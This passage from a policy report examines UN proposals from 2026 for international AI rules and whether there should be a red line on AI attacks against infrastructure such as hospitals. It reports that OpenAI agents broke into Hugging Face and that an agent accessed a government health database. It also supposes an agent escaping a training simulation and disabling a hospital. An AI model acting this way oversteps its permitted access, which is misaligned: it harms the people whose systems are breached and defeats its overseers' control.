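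In Barbados, Guterres raised cyberattacks again, this time as part of his case for the framework. He said that recent outages and cyberattacks had exposed how vulnerable the world's digital systems were, that AI was amplifying the threats, and that AI systems were behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". The last point fits the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In Geneva, he had not given cyberattacks as a reason for action on AI. He still asked for better management of the risk, and his list of actions did not include a prohibition.

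The next day he took the proposal to the Security Council, which can discuss military matters freely. He called for common baselines for frontier AI systems (the most capable ones), common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and "the safeguards those risks demand". In Xinhua's account, he mentioned cyberspace once, with outer space and the life sciences, as an area where military AI can amplify risks. The three dangers to peace he highlighted were AI on the battlefield, falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between countries. He did not include attacks on infrastructure among them.

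### Could the baselines include a rule on infrastructure?

Guterres has left the content of the baselines almost entirely open, so they could include a rule on AI systems that can attack infrastructure. A baseline is a minimum that every system has to meet. States could agree, for example, that developers must test every frontier model for its ability to attack industrial control systems, and must not release the weights of a model whose ability exceeds some threshold. Such a rule would be close to the infrastructure example on the Global Call's website, and Guterres's phrase about the safeguards that risks demand is broad enough to include it.

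Such a baseline would depend on reliable tests, and the Scientific Panel's evidence suggests nobody has them yet. The common evaluation methods Guterres proposes would have to come first, and they are probably the most useful part of his proposal for anyone who wants a red line later. Reports of near misses would also help show which abilities lead to real break-ins.

In Barbados, Guterres also accepted that national approaches would differ, while asking for comparable evaluations and common terminology, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). That is a sensible way to get many governments to agree on testing, but it works poorly for a red line. A red line has to be the same everywhere, because otherwise a developer that can't release a dangerous agent in one country could release it from another.

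Even a strict baseline on release would not stop a state from attacking with an agent it had not released. To forbid such attacks, states would need a rule on conduct like the one in the 2023 brief, and Guterres has not included such a rule in the framework.

### Does he dramatise the issue?

After the September address, Henry Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, criticised both Guterres and Donald Trump, who had dismissed fears about AI from the same podium. Hoffmann told Borenstein that one made AI sound like "a science-fiction movie" and the other treated it as no problem at all. He thought both men pushed people to take sides, when the interesting question was which mechanisms give people control over powerful autonomous systems.

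The best reply is that Guterres did propose mechanisms. In the same address in which he spoke of "killer robots", he also proposed a framework and independent oversight, and two months later he set out what the framework should include. In Barbados he said that the aim was not "to stop innovation or spread fear" but to let people's ability to manage AI keep pace with it. "Killer robots" is a lurid name, but he uses it to refer to a specific class of weapon and to make a specific legal demand. He also can't make law, so vivid language is one of the few tools he has.

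Hoffmann has a point about infrastructure, though. Ransomware in hospitals is a familiar problem, and by the autumn of 2026 there was good public evidence that AI was making break-ins easier. Yet Guterres's most memorable lines and his only treaty demand were about autonomous weapons. He gave cyberattacks a sentence or two in most speeches and didn't mention them in Geneva. His framework is also still a list of headings that doesn't yet specify who would provide oversight, what they could inspect or what would happen to a company that failed an inspection.

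### Who will take over the proposal

Guterres won't be in office to fill in those details, because his term ends on 31 December 2026 and the year he gave states to develop the framework runs to November 2027. AP's *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that, as of 4 December, the Security Council was considering eight candidates and had not agreed on a successor. *ΟΗΕ* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, reported that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica came first in the Council's tenth informal vote, with eleven members in favour and four against. Eleven votes would be enough in a formal ballot unless one of the four opponents was a permanent member and vetoed her.

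The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and the UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council can't agree on a candidate, as Massoud noted in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (2026). Guterres's successor will be free to pursue the framework, revive the 2023 call on infrastructure, or drop both.

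## Where governments and advocates disagree about an infrastructure red line

Governments disagree about whether to govern AI jointly at all, and they have barely begun to argue about a red line for infrastructure. In three Security Council debates between September 2025 and November 2026, several governments warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks, but none appears to have asked for a ban on using AI to attack infrastructure. The arguments for and against such a ban therefore come mostly from wider disputes.

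### What the first Global Dialogue produced

The Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In their summary, the Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, named four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists. Delegations broadly agreed that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks, that deep divides between countries persist, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

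Guterres named red lines among his four priorities when he opened the meeting, but none of the four areas of convergence includes red lines or cyberattacks. Two of his other concerns, capacity and the safety of children, are included. Infrastructure comes up only as something that many countries lack, along with computing power, data and skills.

This is only modest evidence of what governments think. A list of shared views leaves out whatever delegations disputed, so a few governments could have called for a ban without changing the list. The agenda also shaped the list. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that the Co-Chairs had set four themes in advance. The first two (AI's wider implications and the divides between countries) reappear almost unchanged as areas of convergence.

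The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Its Co-Chairs have to seek governments' agreement on "common understandings", so a sentence about infrastructure would carry more weight there than in the Geneva summary. Advocates who want such a sentence have about five months to find governments willing to propose it.

### What governments and companies told the Security Council

Speakers mentioned cyberattacks repeatedly but briefly in the Council's debate of 24 September 2025. According to the transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), South Korea's president warned of surging cyberattacks if AI escaped human control. Slovenia's president listed AI-accelerated attacks among the misuses of AI, and Greece's prime minister said AI could amplify cyberattacks. The three leaders asked for common norms, regular briefings by the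 Secretary-General and investment in defensive AI.

Poland's president said his country had recorded over 100,000 confirmed cyber incidents in 2024 and blamed mainly Russia, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He wanted the Council to lead on rules for AI in armed conflict, but he also saw AI as a defence against cyberattacks, saying it "can be our shield on this new cyberbattlefield."

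Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told the same meeting that he and about 200 others had just called for international red lines. He also said that malicious actors were already using AI in cyberattacks, but he didn't propose a red line specifically on such attacks.

A year later, on 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it spreads expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke at the meeting. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI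 said "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions and that governments would have to cooperate.

According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. The ban he sought covered only biological weapons. The testing standards could cover a model's ability to attack a power grid, but they would not prohibit using AI for such an attack.

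India called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict at the debate of 24 November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). This would require human involvement in decisions without banning attacks. The Security Council's new informal group of experts on technology, peace and security had met for the first time six days earlier, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could take up infrastructure, but it can't bind anyone because it is informal.

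### The American refusal and the replies to it

The United States rejects global governance of AI in general. In September 2025 its delegate told the Council that overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) described his alternative as partnerships among free-market economies.

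Donald Trump told the General Assembly that September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared predictions of an AI disaster to warnings about climate change that he considers false, as Borenstein reported. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He instead offered allies a share of the benefits.

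This objection is serious. A world body with real power over AI would be valuable to any government that wanted to control information or hold back a rival, and authoritarian states would help to run it. Companies in open societies would probably obey its limits more faithfully than secret military programmes elsewhere.

But the argument is much stronger against rules on systems than against rules on conduct. A ban on attacking hospitals does not slow an American laboratory or give anyone authority over it. American experts joined the consensus on the 2015 infrastructure norm, and the statements above do not repudiate it. By October 2026 the United States also had a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, which suggests that Washington will accept some international agreements on AI if they are small and it negotiates them directly.

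China presents itself as the more cooperative power. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September 2026 that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against exclusive technology blocs. He also urged governments to promote open-source models, which China itself relies on.

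European governments made the most direct case for common rules. The French foreign minister said AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and urged states to write rules together at the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said AI companies themselves had stated that they could not be left to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". Britain plans to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

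Many developing countries want both protection from AI's harms and access to the technology. In 2025 Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and private companies could do to everyone else, and Panama's foreign minister urgently called for international regulation. At the Barbados summit in November 2026, participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua. They also wanted shared regional pools of computing power, and the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Protection and access conflict if a safety rule stops companies from releasing the free models that poorer countries depend on.

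Russia's position was closer to that of the United States than to China's. Its delegate said in September 2026 that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide its own controls. Both the United States and Russia can veto a binding Security Council decision.

### One hospital, three attackers

If someone shuts down a hospital's computer network, doctors can lose patient records and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. The rules that apply depend on who did it, even though the harm to patients is the same.

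In the first version, a state's military operators use an AI agent to break in. The 2015 infrastructure norm applies, since the operators act for a state and mean to do damage. Its exception for lawful operations matters less for a hospital than for a power station, because the laws of war give hospitals special protection. Hospitals lose that protection only if someone uses them to harm the enemy. A rule against releasing dangerous AI wouldn't apply, because the military never released its agent. A rule requiring a human decision wouldn't help either, because an officer gave the order.

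In the second version, criminals download an openly released model, strip out its safeguards and use it to encrypt the hospital's files for ransom. National laws against hacking apply to them, though the 2015 norm does not. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires states that join it to have such laws. The attack is therefore already illegal in most places, but the criminals may be abroad and hard to catch. A rule on systems could have helped earlier, if it had required the developer to test the model and keep its weights private.

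In the third version, a company tells its agent to practise on a simulated network, and the agent gets out of the simulation and disables the real hospital. No state is involved and nobody intended the damage, so the norm doesn't apply. Criminal laws on hacking usually require intent as well. The hospital could sue the company for negligence, but only after the damage was done. A rule on systems applies if it covers training and testing, but if it covers only release, the company can argue that it never released the agent.

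| Who shuts down the hospital | Rule on conduct | Rule on systems | Rule on human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State operators using AI | The 2015 norm applies but is voluntary | A release rule does not apply; a ban on building would, unless it exempted armed forces | No breach, since an officer chose to attack |
| Criminals using an open model | Criminal law applies; the 2015 norm does not | A release rule applies to the developer | No breach, since the criminals chose to attack |
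| A company's agent outside its instructions | The 2015 norm does not apply, and criminal law probably does not | Applies if the rule covers training and testing | Breach, but nobody chose to commit it |

The third case is now plausible. One reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. Another is that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, as Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the September 2026 Council meeting. This shows that such agents can reach health systems, though reading a database is much less serious than shutting down a hospital.

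### Is the 2015 norm already enough?

A government that opposes a new rule can point out that the existing one applies whatever tools an attacker uses, so it already covers AI agents and will still cover whatever replaces them. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted the existing rule, and getting all three to agree on one again would be very hard today. A special rule for AI might even weaken the existing one. States could take it to mean that attacks without AI are less serious, or they could use it as an opening to renegotiate the existing text in a forum where any one of them can block agreement.

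Advocates can respond by citing the second and third hospital cases, which the norm does not cover. They can also question how much the norm restrains states. Poland's 100,000 incidents came nine years after it. That figure is only a rough guide, because an "incident" can be trivial and many were probably not attacks on infrastructure. Still, it doesn't suggest that the norm has had much effect on the attackers Poland has in mind.

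On attacks by states, defenders of the existing norm are mostly right about its wording, because mentioning AI would add little. The norm lacks consequences for states that break it. Laws against attacks by criminals also exist, but they need better enforcement. The real gap in the rules concerns AI developers, since no international rule specifies what a company must do before it trains or releases an agent that can break into a hospital's computer systems.

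### Should a rule bind states or developers?

A rule on state conduct puts the duty on those who decide to do harm. Defenders can still use AI to find and repair flaws, and poorer countries don't have to give up open models. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told the Council in 2025 that a handful of companies in a few countries already build the most advanced models, and that "access must be the north star". A strict limit on releasing models would add to that concentration.

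The first argument for binding developers is that they can hold back a dangerous model before anyone uses it in an attack. Regulators would also have far fewer parties to watch, because only a few companies can build a frontier model, while millions of people could misuse a published one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* adds that fines and criminal penalties can't deter irreversible harms, such as a permanent loss of control over AI.

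The hospital cases suggest that governments need both kinds of rule, because each covers an attacker that the other misses. A release rule is politically awkward because China, the major AI power most open to UN oversight, also promotes the open models that such a rule would restrict. A high threshold would reduce this conflict by restricting only the few models that could disrupt a hospital or a power grid with little human help, but governments would have to agree on the threshold.

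### Could anyone check?

A rule on conduct depends on finding out who attacked, and AI probably makes that harder. In December 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, told the Council that hackers could use AI to make attacks "more destructive, harder to trace", according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. Investigators often recognise attackers by their habits and tools, but those clues are less useful if a spy agency and a criminal gang both use the same downloaded model.

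States still blame each other publicly, as Poland did, so attribution isn't hopeless. Attribution was quick in the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. A state that had attacked a hospital would have good reason to deny it.

A rule on systems depends on showing what a model can do. The OECD-hosted essay argues for red lines but concedes that developers of today's language models "probably" can't prove that their systems will stay within a given limit. People keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards, and nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough to rule out further failures. A sceptic could fairly conclude that governments would be agreeing to a rule that no company could comply with.

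The essay replies that nuclear regulators set the required level of safety first, and an operator who can't meet it doesn't get to run a plant. For infrastructure, it suggests starting on definitions by fixing one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then narrowing the gap. A model that finds flaws in its user's own code would be acceptable, while an agent that hacks into a hospital from the open internet and disables it without human help would not. The gap is wide, since most frontier models now fall between these two cases.

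Bengio told the Council in 2025 that agreements between countries that distrust each other need technical means of verification, as nuclear treaties did, and that researchers were working on software and hardware for this. A limit on open release is the most practical rule to verify, provided someone independent tests the model first, because publishing a model's weights is a public act. Inspectors would find it far harder to prove that an army has no attack agent on its own computers.

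### Is the UN the right place?

The case for the UN rests on its membership, because hospitals everywhere are exposed and most countries have no seat in the smaller groups where rich governments discuss AI. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when there are fewer other ways to cooperate. Interest has also grown. In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

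Critics say the UN is too slow. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes many of its processes as products of "an era of telegrams" that now face threats moving "at the speed of algorithms". Autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. In mid-November 2026, after years of talks and repeated appeals from the Secretary-General, around 100 countries pushed in Geneva for negotiations on a treaty and failed.

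The American refusal is a bigger obstacle than speed. A release rule without the United States would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and give Chinese developers a reason to stay out too. Smaller agreements look more likely to come first, such as common testing standards in the G20 or a wider version of the US–China deal on incidents. The UN could later extend them to other countries, although those countries could reasonably object to rules they had no part in writing.

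### The end-of-2026 deadline

As of 5 December, governments had not reached the agreement proposed in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and they will almost certainly miss its end-of-2026 deadline. The Global Mechanism's working-level groups are very unlikely to produce a red line at their first session, also in December.

The UN route the organisers suggested failed. The Scientific Panel wrote its first brief on the Hugging Face incident, not on workable red lines, and the areas of convergence from Geneva included nothing on red lines for the General Assembly to build on. The campaign had asked only for a political agreement, which governments can reach much faster than a treaty, so the slow pace of treaty-making doesn't explain the failure.

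A group of willing states could still start without the rest, which is the organisers' fallback. France and Britain are plausible members, given what they told the Council, but neither has proposed a red line on infrastructure there.
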